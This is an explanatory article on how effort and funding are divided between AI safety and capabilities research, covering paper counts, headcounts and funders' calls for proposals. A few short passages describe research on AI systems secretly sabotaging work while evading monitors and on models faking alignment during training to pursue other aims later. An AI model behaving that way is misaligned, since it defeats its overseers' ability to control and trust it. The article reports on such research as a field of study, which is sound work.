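# The opportunity costs of AI safety research, and how effort is divided between safety and capabilities

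## What an opportunity cost is in AI research

Capability research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm, whether by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping their developers' control. Both need skilled people, money, computing power and attention. A laboratory or funder that uses any of these for one kind of research cannot also use it for the other.

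David Henderson, who edits an encyclopedia of economics, defines opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative use of a resource. Suppose a foundation has $1 million and two applicants who each need all of it. One group wants to build a test for deception in chatbots, and the other wants to develop a mathematical theory of how an AI system's goals change as it learns. The foundation's staff judge the test to be worth 8 on their own scale and the theory 6, so funding the test has an opportunity cost of 6. If a third applicant proposes a project worth 7, the opportunity cost rises to 7, although the test hasn't changed. It does not rise to 13, because the $1 million could have paid for only one of the rejected projects.

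The price of an activity can be a poor guide to its opportunity cost. Henderson gives the example of a student whose year at college costs $12,000 in tuition and subsidy. The student could have earned $20,000 by working instead, so the true cost of the year is $32,000. He leaves out room and board because the student would need food and housing either way. The cost of a safety fellowship likewise depends on both the stipend and what the fellow would otherwise have done with the year, which might have been capability research at a company, another safety project, or the same project with someone else's funding. In the last case, the fellowship adds no safety research directly and only frees the other funder's money for something else.

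### Marginal and average value

A funder of safety research decides where the next researcher, dollar or hour on a chip should go, and hardly anyone has to decide what the field as a whole is worth. Economists call this next unit the marginal unit, and its value can differ a good deal from the average value of the units already spent. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin*, a reference page from the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, gives an example. A thousand people have worked in an area and each has produced 10 units of value, but one more person would add only 5, perhaps because the easier problems have been solved. The average would still be almost exactly 10 after that person joined, but someone deciding whether to enter the area should go by the 5 units they would add.

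Suppose a smaller field has 20 people who have produced 6 units each, and a twenty-first would also produce 6. A newcomer would do more good there than in the larger field, even though the larger field has the higher average. This can be true even if the larger field should have most of the world's researchers, because it may already have them.

The general rule takes one line of mathematics. Suppose someone divides a total R between safety, which gets *s*, and capability, which gets R − *s*. Write the value of the safety work as *f*(*s*) and of the capability work as *g*(R − *s*). If returns diminish on both sides and the best split gives something to each, total value is greatest where

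*f*′(*s*) = *g*′(R − *s*),

that is, where the last unit on each side adds the same amount. If the last unit of safety research adds more than the last unit of capability research, moving a unit across is a gain. So a safety share, the fraction of some total that goes to safety research, cannot show by itself whether the split is a good one. Two percent could be too little or too much. Much of the disagreement is really about *g*′. People who expect faster AI progress to cure diseases put it high. People who expect it to bring dangerous systems sooner put it low, and some of them put it below zero.

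Returns can also increase. A theory group of two may get little done until it has enough members to check one another's proofs, in which case the next person adds more than the average member so far. *Room for more funding*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, describes how the charity evaluator GiveWell considers whether an organisation can absorb extra money before the returns fall steeply. An AI safety group with plenty of money and nobody to hire has no room for more funding, however good its past work. It needs people rather than money, so it matters which resource is scarce and how easily that resource can be moved.

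### How easily the four resources move

Researchers cannot quickly move between fields that require different skills. Someone who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model, has usually spent years learning to run experiments on such models. Agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goals, reasoning and agency, is mostly done without experiments and requires different training. An interpretability researcher would need time to retrain for it, and a grant would not speed that up much.

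The best figures on what it costs to redirect a scientist come from medicine. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied grant competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. He also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate that a scientist would require about $4 million to take on a project 30 percent different from earlier work, which is more than any of the agency's common grants pays.

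Moving to a new subject also seems to hurt researchers' work. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers strayed from their previous subjects across millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new research fell steeply with the distance. They call this the "pivot penalty". However, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the academic paper on the same grants, suggests that targeted money may attract more productive scientists, whose output could more than cover the extra cost.

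It is unclear how far the medical figures apply to AI. A programmer who leaves a capability team for a safety team may keep the same tools and study the same models, so the switch should cost much less than $4 million. Moving from experiments to theory seems more like the cases Myers studied, and may be harder.

Money is easy to redirect until a contract commits it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, has committed a large amount this way. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports, citing the company's stock-market prospectus, that its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026. Most of its large computing deals run into the 2030s, and it can leave few of them freely. A philanthropic foundation with cash in the bank can redirect its money far more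 freely, though only if there are people and projects to fund.

Compute is the computing power used to train, study and run AI systems. The Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), includes chips, the data centres that house them and electricity in compute, and names it as Anthropic's largest expense. In principle, a chip can answer a customer's question and then run a safety experiment as soon as an engineer loads a different program. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. He also quotes the company's warning that leased or dedicated equipment might suit its later needs badly, so the pool is less flexible than that description implies. Changing the pool's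 size takes even longer, because Anthropic links its present revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware.

The main obstacle to dividing compute differently, then, is the value of its current uses. Anthropic told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it has, so somebody would have paid for the chip time that a safety experiment uses.

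Attention is the hardest of the four to measure. It includes the time that company leaders, government officials and journal reviewers can give to a problem, and which problems new students hear about. It can shift within days of an accident or a product launch, and nobody can store it or buy it directly. It affects the other resources too, since students tend to train for the problems that people around them discuss, and those choices last for years.

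### What large language models are, and what training one involves

Most of the effort in AI safety and capabilities research now goes into large language models. A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Claude and ChatGPT are both built on large language models, many of which now also handle images.

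The calculation runs through a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training finds good values for the parameters, starting from random ones. The computer takes a passage of real text, hides the next token and has the network assign probabilities to the candidates. It then calculates an error, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. At *p* = 0.5 the error is about 0.7, and at *p* = 0.01 it is about 4.6. The computer works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, shifts them all slightly that way, and repeats the process on more text, for trillions of tokens in the largest models.

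After its initial training, a language model can continue any text but is an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. They also have it attempt tasks and adjust its parameters to favour the attempts that people or automatic checks score highly. This later training can make the model better at programming and teach it to refuse a request for a weapon design, so capability and safety researchers often use the same methods on the same chips.

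A finished model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so developers learn about it by testing the model or examining its inner workings. Much safety research consists of this kind of testing and examination.

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Consider a safety researcher who studies how a language model represents false statements. If she leaves to improve the model's programming skills, effort moves from safety to capability research. If she takes up agent foundations instead, safety's share of effort stays the same, but effort within safety moves from existing-systems work, which deals with the kind of model now in use, to new-approach work, which seeks a different kind of AI system or a theory not tied to present models.

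Her employer might also give up on language models and build, say, a system that learns from video how physical objects behave and uses that to plan its actions. This is a choice between designs within AI as a whole, and it too could leave the safety share unchanged if the company kept the same fraction of its staff on safety.

Keeping these apart matters because people often use evidence about one in arguments about another. Proof that language models had reached a dead end would not show that safety research was short of money. It might lower the value of work on existing systems, since some findings about language models would not carry over to their successors, but that claim needs its own support. Gan also points out that safety and capabilities research are hard to tell apart from outside, and that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities. Anyone counting the two therefore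 has to choose where to draw the line between them.

Gan divides a laboratory's compute among capability research, safety research and serving paying customers, a use that the simple contrast between safety and capabilities leaves out. The opportunity cost of a safety experiment can therefore depend on where its chips come from. If they come from customers, the opportunity cost is the service those customers lose, and new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If they come from capability research, the next models come later.

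### Speeding up the protective technology

One source of the case for caring about how AI research is split between safety and capabilities, and not only about total spending, is *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom starts by arguing that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent, because there are many independent powers and limited means of monitoring them. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but for others, such as destructive self-replicating machines, a single breach could end humanity.

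People can influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom therefore proposes "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. A development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, with some exceptions.

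A toy calculation shows what this implies for AI. Suppose systems become dangerous once capability reaches 100 points, that the world needs 20 points of safety knowledge by then, and that effort turns into points at a constant rate. If research adds 10 points of capability and 1 of safety a year, systems become dangerous in year 10, when the world has only half the safety knowledge it needs. Doubling both efforts brings the danger forward to year 5, still with 10 points of safety. Moving one point a year from capability to safety instead delays the danger until about year 11, when the world has about 22 points. In this model, the level of safety knowledge when systems become dangerous depends only on the ratio of safety to capability effort, not on the total.

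In real research, some safety lessons may take years to learn whatever the budget, in which case doubling everything would leave the world worse prepared. Others may need a more capable model to study. The principle also doesn't determine by itself which technologies to hold back. In the same paper, Bostrom lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting. He writes that it has dangers of its own, but that people will have to face those at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other risks. Someone could accept his principle and still object to applying it this way.

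### Too little safety research, or the wrong kind

One complaint about the present division is that safety gets too small a share. In a 2024 proposal that Gan cites, Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Another complaint is that safety effort goes to the wrong work, because companies hire safety researchers to improve how current products behave, which leaves fewer people for the theoretical problems that may determine whether much more powerful systems are safe.

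Safety research could be getting too few resources and also be focused on the wrong work, but the two claims need different evidence. The first requires showing that the next researcher or chip-hour would do more good in safety than where it would otherwise go; a small share for safety is not enough to show this. The second requires comparing, within safety, the good done by one more person working on today's models with that done by one more working on new approaches, allowing for what it takes to retrain anyone who moves. A funder persuaded only of the first claim could expand existing teams, but if the second is also true, much of that money would go to the work that least needs it.

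## How many papers and people work on safety

Papers are the easiest kind of research effort to count because they are public, dated, and list their authors. In 2026 a team classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These papers are a good part of the field's most visible research, since computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals.

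The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covered risks from the most advanced systems and from systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent of the total.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
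|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share of papers on safety rose about 25-fold in seven years, with the sharpest jump between 2023 and 2024. The dataset doesn't yet include NeurIPS 2026, which meets at the end of the year. The three conferences have had similar safety shares, so NeurIPS will probably add many papers without changing the percentage much.

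The number of papers outside the safety class also grew, from 2,692 in 2019 to 11,505 in 2025, the last full year, so the table doesn't show that safety took room from capability research. The conferences kept accepting 20 to 30 percent of submissions, so a safety paper did not obviously take another paper's place. But some of the people who wrote the 744 safety papers of 2025 would otherwise have spent that time writing something else, and a count of papers can't show what.

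### What the safety papers study

The language model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

| Subject | What it studies | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What goes on inside a trained model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as its developers intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Whether a model withstands inputs built to make it fail | 298 |
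| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Filters and refusals that block harmful use | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities such as helping to make weapons | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching a model at work for signs of trouble | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Whether models mislead people or hide their goals | 34 |
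| Agent foundations | The mathematics and philosophy of goals and agency | 27 |
| Control | Preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it | 9 |
| Six other subjects | Including multi-agent safety, policy and AI welfare | 89 |

The five largest subjects account for 81 percent of the papers, and most of that work deals with the kinds of models now in use. Interpretability has 24 times as many papers as agent foundations. Until 2022, adversarial robustness was the largest subject, and several of the smaller ones, such as monitoring and scheming, barely existed.

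These figures probably understate how much theory there is. The classification leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which the team says contain a large part of safety research. It therefore misses an argument about agency that a mathematician posts on a forum, whereas an interpretability researcher with a finished experiment has an obvious reason to submit it to a conference.

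Giving each paper a single label is also a problem because research on training often serves both safety and capability. The team published its rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check the doubtful cases. It did not score how relevant each paper is to catastrophic risk, because it found that language models judge this poorly.

### Who leads the papers, and who pays

The team then searched the full texts for a list of known safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and had a language model check each match and credit each paper to the organisation that seemed to have led the work. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, came first with 48 papers. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. Mila's figure is somewhat too high because the model sometimes credited it with papers that its members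 had only co-written or mentored.

The order changes if a paper counts toward the organization of every listed author. Google DeepMind then appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, because company researchers often join or mentor work that others lead. Among philanthropic funders, authors thanked Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

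In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the team could retrieve, or 16 percent, had a visible link to an organisation or funder on the list, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The search covered only the first page of each paper and the start of its acknowledgements. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share by only one or two percentage points.

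So most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated safety field, many of them presumably at universities with ordinary research grants. If they are doing work that safety funders would have wanted, the field has gained hundreds of papers a year at little cost to those funders. But they may have been doing much the same work all along and only changed how they describe it. Machine-learning researchers studied adversarial robustness long before most of them worried about advanced AI, and an abstract that mentions safety is more likely to be classified as safety research than one that describes the same experiment in other words.

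### A wider definition of safety

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates a far larger total of about 45,000 AI safety articles released between 2018 and 2023. That was about 2 percent of all AI research, even though the yearly number had grown by 312 percent.

ETO has since moved its window to 2019–2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles in those years, which ETO reports as 21 percent of the total, implying about 56,000 safety articles overall. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be a little under 3 percent.

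Over the same six years, 585 of the 31,566 papers in the conference classification, or 1.9 percent, were classified as safety papers. ETO counted nearly a hundred times as many safety articles, but their share of the total was only about one and a half times as high. Much of the difference in the counts is due to ETO searching about sixty times as many articles.

The rest comes from what each source counts as safety. ETO includes any research that focuses on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. That covers explaining a system's decisions, handling noisy data, removing bias and designing the way people interact with the system. ETO would count a paper on whether a credit-scoring program discriminates by race, while the conference classification would put it under ethics and fairness, outside safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*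 lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its notable clusters, and few people who fear losing control of advanced AI have those topics in mind when they talk about safety.

The list of companies shows how different the two fields are. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten in ETO's count of safety articles for 2019–2024. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, had 93 articles, more than the chip company Nvidia, which had 83.

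ETO's broad definition of safety research raises the share, but ETO also divides by a broad total, which lowers it. That total includes a great deal of applied work, such as software that reads medical scans, and much of that work has little to do with safety on any definition. Broadening both the definition and the total can leave the percentage almost unchanged, so two counts that both give "about 2 percent" may cover mostly different papers.

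ETO's definition is wide, but it usually leaves out research agendas and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean. ETO is also less likely to count papers whose main contribution is abstract, such as reframing a problem, which would probably exclude much of agent foundations. Its count is therefore a poor guide to how much effort goes into new approaches, even though it is the largest.

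ETO's counts also depend on how it applied the definition. Its staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand. They then wrote rules, mostly based on keywords, to guess whether an article was about safety, and kept the rules whose guesses were right at least 74 percent of the time. They used these rules together to label a larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on those labels to sort the rest. ETO asks readers to treat the results as estimates. ETO's *Documentation* adds that the data cover only public work and omit articles without an English title or abstract, which excludes a good deal of Chinese research.

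### What the laboratories publish

That last limit matters most at the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models available. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to measure safety's share of research at these companies from their own publications. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The author used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

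The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The author concludes that this reputation is based mostly on Anthropic's output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The count left out a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its alignment studies. The author also concedes that the decline may only mean that the product side of the company has started to publish more. The count also treats every item as equal, whether it is a blog post or a paper, even though a company may announce one project on its front page and list twenty others in an index.

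A more basic objection is that laboratories publish little of the research that improves their best models, because competitors would use it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 capability projects and 10 safety projects. If it publishes 10 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety projects, safety makes up 44 percent of its publications but only 9 percent of its research. If it then publishes only 5 capability projects, the safety share of its publications rises to 62 percent, although its research hasn't changed. OpenAI's rising share could partly reflect growing secrecy. The distortion is smaller for a company that publishes a lot of research unrelated to its main models, as Google DeepMind does in the natural sciences, because that research lowers its published safety share.

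*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that compares companies with universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used keywords and a language model to sort the papers, and classed 1,178 of them as work on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a company that employed two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper.

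By this count, 16 percent of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. Both figures are several times higher than the conference share for most of the period, partly because the definition includes bias, privacy and security, and partly because the total includes only generative AI papers from a few leading institutions. The companies' 16 percent also overstates safety's share of their research if they hold back capability papers more than safety papers. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons.

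Companies and universities differ more clearly in their subjects than in their totals. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while university researchers did most of the work on ethics and bias. The companies' papers were also cited far more often. Across all generative AI, their 1,527 papers (after splitting the credit) had 119,845 citations, and the universities' 3,578 had 78,858. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities.

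The study's main criticism is that companies neglect the harms of products already in use. A keyword search for topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright matched 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation, while companies published 8. The gap was much smaller for accuracy, which includes the false statements that chatbots make up. Universities published 28 papers on it and companies 24, although universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Companies may work harder on accuracy because errors annoy their customers.

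The 4 and 6 percent figures, however, overstate how much published research addresses these risks, at companies and universities alike. The search covered all the papers, whether or not they were about safety, so an article on using a language model for financial forecasts would match. Only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones counted as safety and reliability research. Strauss and colleagues blame the small amount of research on commercial motives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harm, but their data show only which topics researchers published on, not why they chose them.

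### Counting people

The opportunity cost of research is people's time, which headcounts measure more directly than paper counts do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most complete public headcount, estimates that about 600 people worked on technical safety research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Both figures are full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

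The author listed every safety organisation they could find, then used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to make "an intuitive guess" at how many full-time equivalents each one has. The technical list has 67 active organisations with a total of 604 full-time equivalents. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest, with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40. Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI has 15.

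The division by subject is crude because every organisation gets a single label. All of Anthropic's 40 people, for example, count under interpretability. Even so, the three active groups labelled agent foundations have 8 people between them, or 1.3 percent of the total, which is close to the subject's share of conference papers. Another 10 had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where technical research closed in 2024, according to the list. The other list includes the institute as an advocacy group. For other subjects, the shares of papers and people don't match. Two groups with 11 people work on control, yet the conferences accepted only 9 papers on it in eight years.

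The figures for the large laboratories are probably too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. The author counted only full-time safety teams, and agreed that this leaves out staff who work on safety occasionally. The list also misses people outside safety organisations, such as a university researcher who splits the year between detecting deception in chatbots and making them faster. The conference data suggest there are many such people, since about 800 safety papers in 2026 had no detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder, and most papers have several authors.

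The count is also too high in places. The list of non-technical organisations includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of staff there thought that perhaps a quarter worked on the risks of advanced AI. These overcounts seem smaller than the omissions.

Another reader guessed that the true number of technical researchers is 50 to 100 percent higher than the 2025 analysis counted, or between 900 and 1,200. The 2025 analysis has more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 version had fewer than 50 for that year. If each new count adds people who had already been working for years, the current one is probably too low as well.

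But the 2025 analysis also used a different method. It assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. The older version assumed that each organisation grew from one person. Some of the upward revision comes from this change alone, and that part doesn't indicate how many people the count still misses today.

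The same assumption makes growth look slower than it was, because it inflates the early years. The analysis fits a growth rate of 21 percent a year to the technical headcount. A commenter compared this with an estimate of 30 to 40 percent a year for capability research and concluded that safety was falling behind. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Going from 300 people to 600 in three years is growth of 26 percent a year, and even then the count of 600 comes from a longer list than the count of 300.

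No comparable headcount for 2026 has appeared. The number may have grown quickly, since by one estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish safety fellowships that year. If only a tenth of them found full-time research jobs, they would add about a third or more to the 604.

### The missing count of capability researchers

Calculating the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers also requires a count of the second group, and there is no defensible count. The group could include only the few thousand people who design and train frontier models, everyone who publishes on machine learning, or every engineer who improves an AI product. Secrecy distorts the count of papers, and it affects the count of people too, because companies don't disclose how many of their researchers work on what.

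Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates from public information that safety teams make up from less than 1 percent to less than 5 percent of all staff at five large developers. The rest of the staff includes salespeople, lawyers and cooks, so these percentages can't be converted into a ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers.

The ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers can change tenfold depending on who counts as a capability researcher. The 604 people on the technical list would be about one for every ten capability researchers if there were 6,000 of them, and about one for every hundred if there were 60,000. Both totals are hypothetical, but the ratios people quote in arguments about safety rely on totals that are no better established.

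## Who funds safety research and what they choose to fund

Outside the AI companies, philanthropists pay for much of the work at dedicated safety organisations, and governments and company foundations pay for some of it. The fullest overview of the philanthropic part is a list that one person compiled from public information in the summer of 2026. Its main entries are these:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it gives |
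|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | $1B | Mostly looks for grantees itself |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not known | $350M | Advises wealthy donors on where to give |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | $30M | Runs grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | not known | $100M | Favours work on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
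| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | Concentrates on academic research |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $6M | Lets individual grantmakers decide alone, in public |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |

A few smaller funders bring the total to roughly $550 million for 2025 and almost $1.8 billion for 2026. The compiler calls many of the figures best guesses, and some are based on very little evidence. For example, Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the compiler doubled that increase to get $350 million for the year. That estimate would be far too high if much of the increase came from a few large gifts in the spring. The totals also count some money twice, because Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has begun to make its own grants. They cover policy work and training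 courses as well as research.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for nearly three quarters of the 2025 total, so its figure matters most. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion expected for 2026. The 2025 figure is lower than the list's $400 million, probably because the two cover different things. The compiler added up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, while Coefficient counted its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", a description that leaves out policy. (Fieldbuilding means training people and starting organisations.)

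Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, but many of its commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, is due more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which mostly measures how fast AI is advancing, is due $68 million over three years. Much of the 2026 total will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later, and part of it will pay for work that many people would not call safety research.

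The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. The compiler estimated it from the Foundation's plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026 and the $130 million in grants it had made so far. Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation's latest pledge covers health research, jobs, the economy and mental health, and that it followed a commitment to spend $25 billion on similar causes. The part estimated for safety is also broad. The Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Within model safety, the Foundation says it will support independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. If the four areas got equal amounts, about $60 million would go to model safety, less than Coefficient has promised Epoch AI.

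### Comparing grants with data-centre spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $410 billion on capital projects, including data centres, in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The $400 million in safety grants on the list is about 0.1 percent of that.

The $410 billion covers much more than capability research. It includes Amazon's warehouses, as well as computers that run search engines, show advertisements and store other companies' files. Most of the equipment will last for years, and safety researchers who rent chips from these companies use some of it too. The figure excludes the salaries of the people who design new models, which are a large cost of capability research.

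The $400 million covers only one funder's grants, including grants for policy work and training. It leaves out other philanthropists, government money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The 0.1 percent doesn't measure the share of research that goes to safety, because it would fall if Amazon built more warehouses and rise if Meta delayed a data centre, even if nobody changed what they were researching.

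A bigger problem is that the two sums belong to different people, who would otherwise spend them differently. If Microsoft cancelled a data centre, it would probably spend the money elsewhere in its business or return it to shareholders, and very little would reach a safety charity. If Coefficient turned down a safety grant, it might fund malaria nets or another safety project instead. The ratio is still a useful reminder of scale, because a philanthropist can't pay for experiments that need a large fraction of a frontier company's computing power.

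### How a call for proposals steers research

A funder influences research before it pays anyone, by telling applicants what it wants. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months, and more if the applications were good. It listed 21 research areas and starred the eight it was especially eager to support. It marked three with a dagger to show that the bar for funding was high, and asked applicants with more than one idea to avoid those.

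All eight starred areas concern the behaviour or inner workings of models like those in use. In one of them, control evaluations, one team sets up monitors and restrictions so that an AI system can do useful work, and an opposing team plays an AI system that is secretly trying to sabotage that work. If the opposing team succeeds before anyone catches it, the restrictions aren't good enough. Other starred areas include finding inputs that make a model break its developers' rules, and testing whether models pretend to share the aims of their training in order to pursue different aims later.

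Open Philanthropy (2025) set a high bar for funding work in three areas: new kinds of language model that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI (including the nature of agency), and entirely new ways to align superintelligence. It thought that the first two had attracted people "out of proportion to" the progress they allowed, and that the third had failed to make clear progress. It also said that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals in these areas from misguided ones.

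A mathematician might be choosing between studying agency in general and estimating how often a language model will do something rare and dangerous. The funder starred the second topic and wanted such work to use cases where ordinary sampling could check the answer, so the mathematician could show within months whether a method worked. For work on agency, the funder asked for a strong record of progress on hard philosophical problems and preferred a link to experiments. Grants for single projects would typically last six months to two years, and a theory of agency may have produced no results by then. A sensible applicant who needs a salary picks the rare-behaviour project, even if they think studying agency is more important.

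The high bar for theory was reasonable, because a foundation that can't tell good theory from bad will waste money funding it. Open Philanthropy also warned that its list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank what matters most. But applicants respond to the stars despite the warning, so the knowledge of a few evaluators can shape the work of a whole field, and the next generation of evaluators will come from the people they funded. Myers found a similar influence on the winners of medical grants.

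The funder also supports work outside this call. In 2026, now called Coefficient Giving, it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will do what the funder calls "rigorous alignment research". This is its largest AI safety grant ever. It also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. Money is therefore available for more mathematical work, at least for people with reputations like these. An unknown theorist who relied on the 2025 call would have had a much harder time getting funded.

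### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and how actionable the results would be. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60.

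One of the 60 grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who study optimisers, the rules that set how a model's parameters change at each step of training. Current optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible models training will produce. Silverstein and a colleague have designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant will pay to test it at a larger scale and to study whether it can steer training towards models that behave as intended. The researchers will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, so the project could help capabilities too.

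Nobody knows yet whether the project will work, but it has a method, a test and a result that other people could use, which helps explain why it passed the first stage. A proposal to find out whether researchers are asking the right questions would do worse on feasibility, and it is unclear how anyone would act on the answer.

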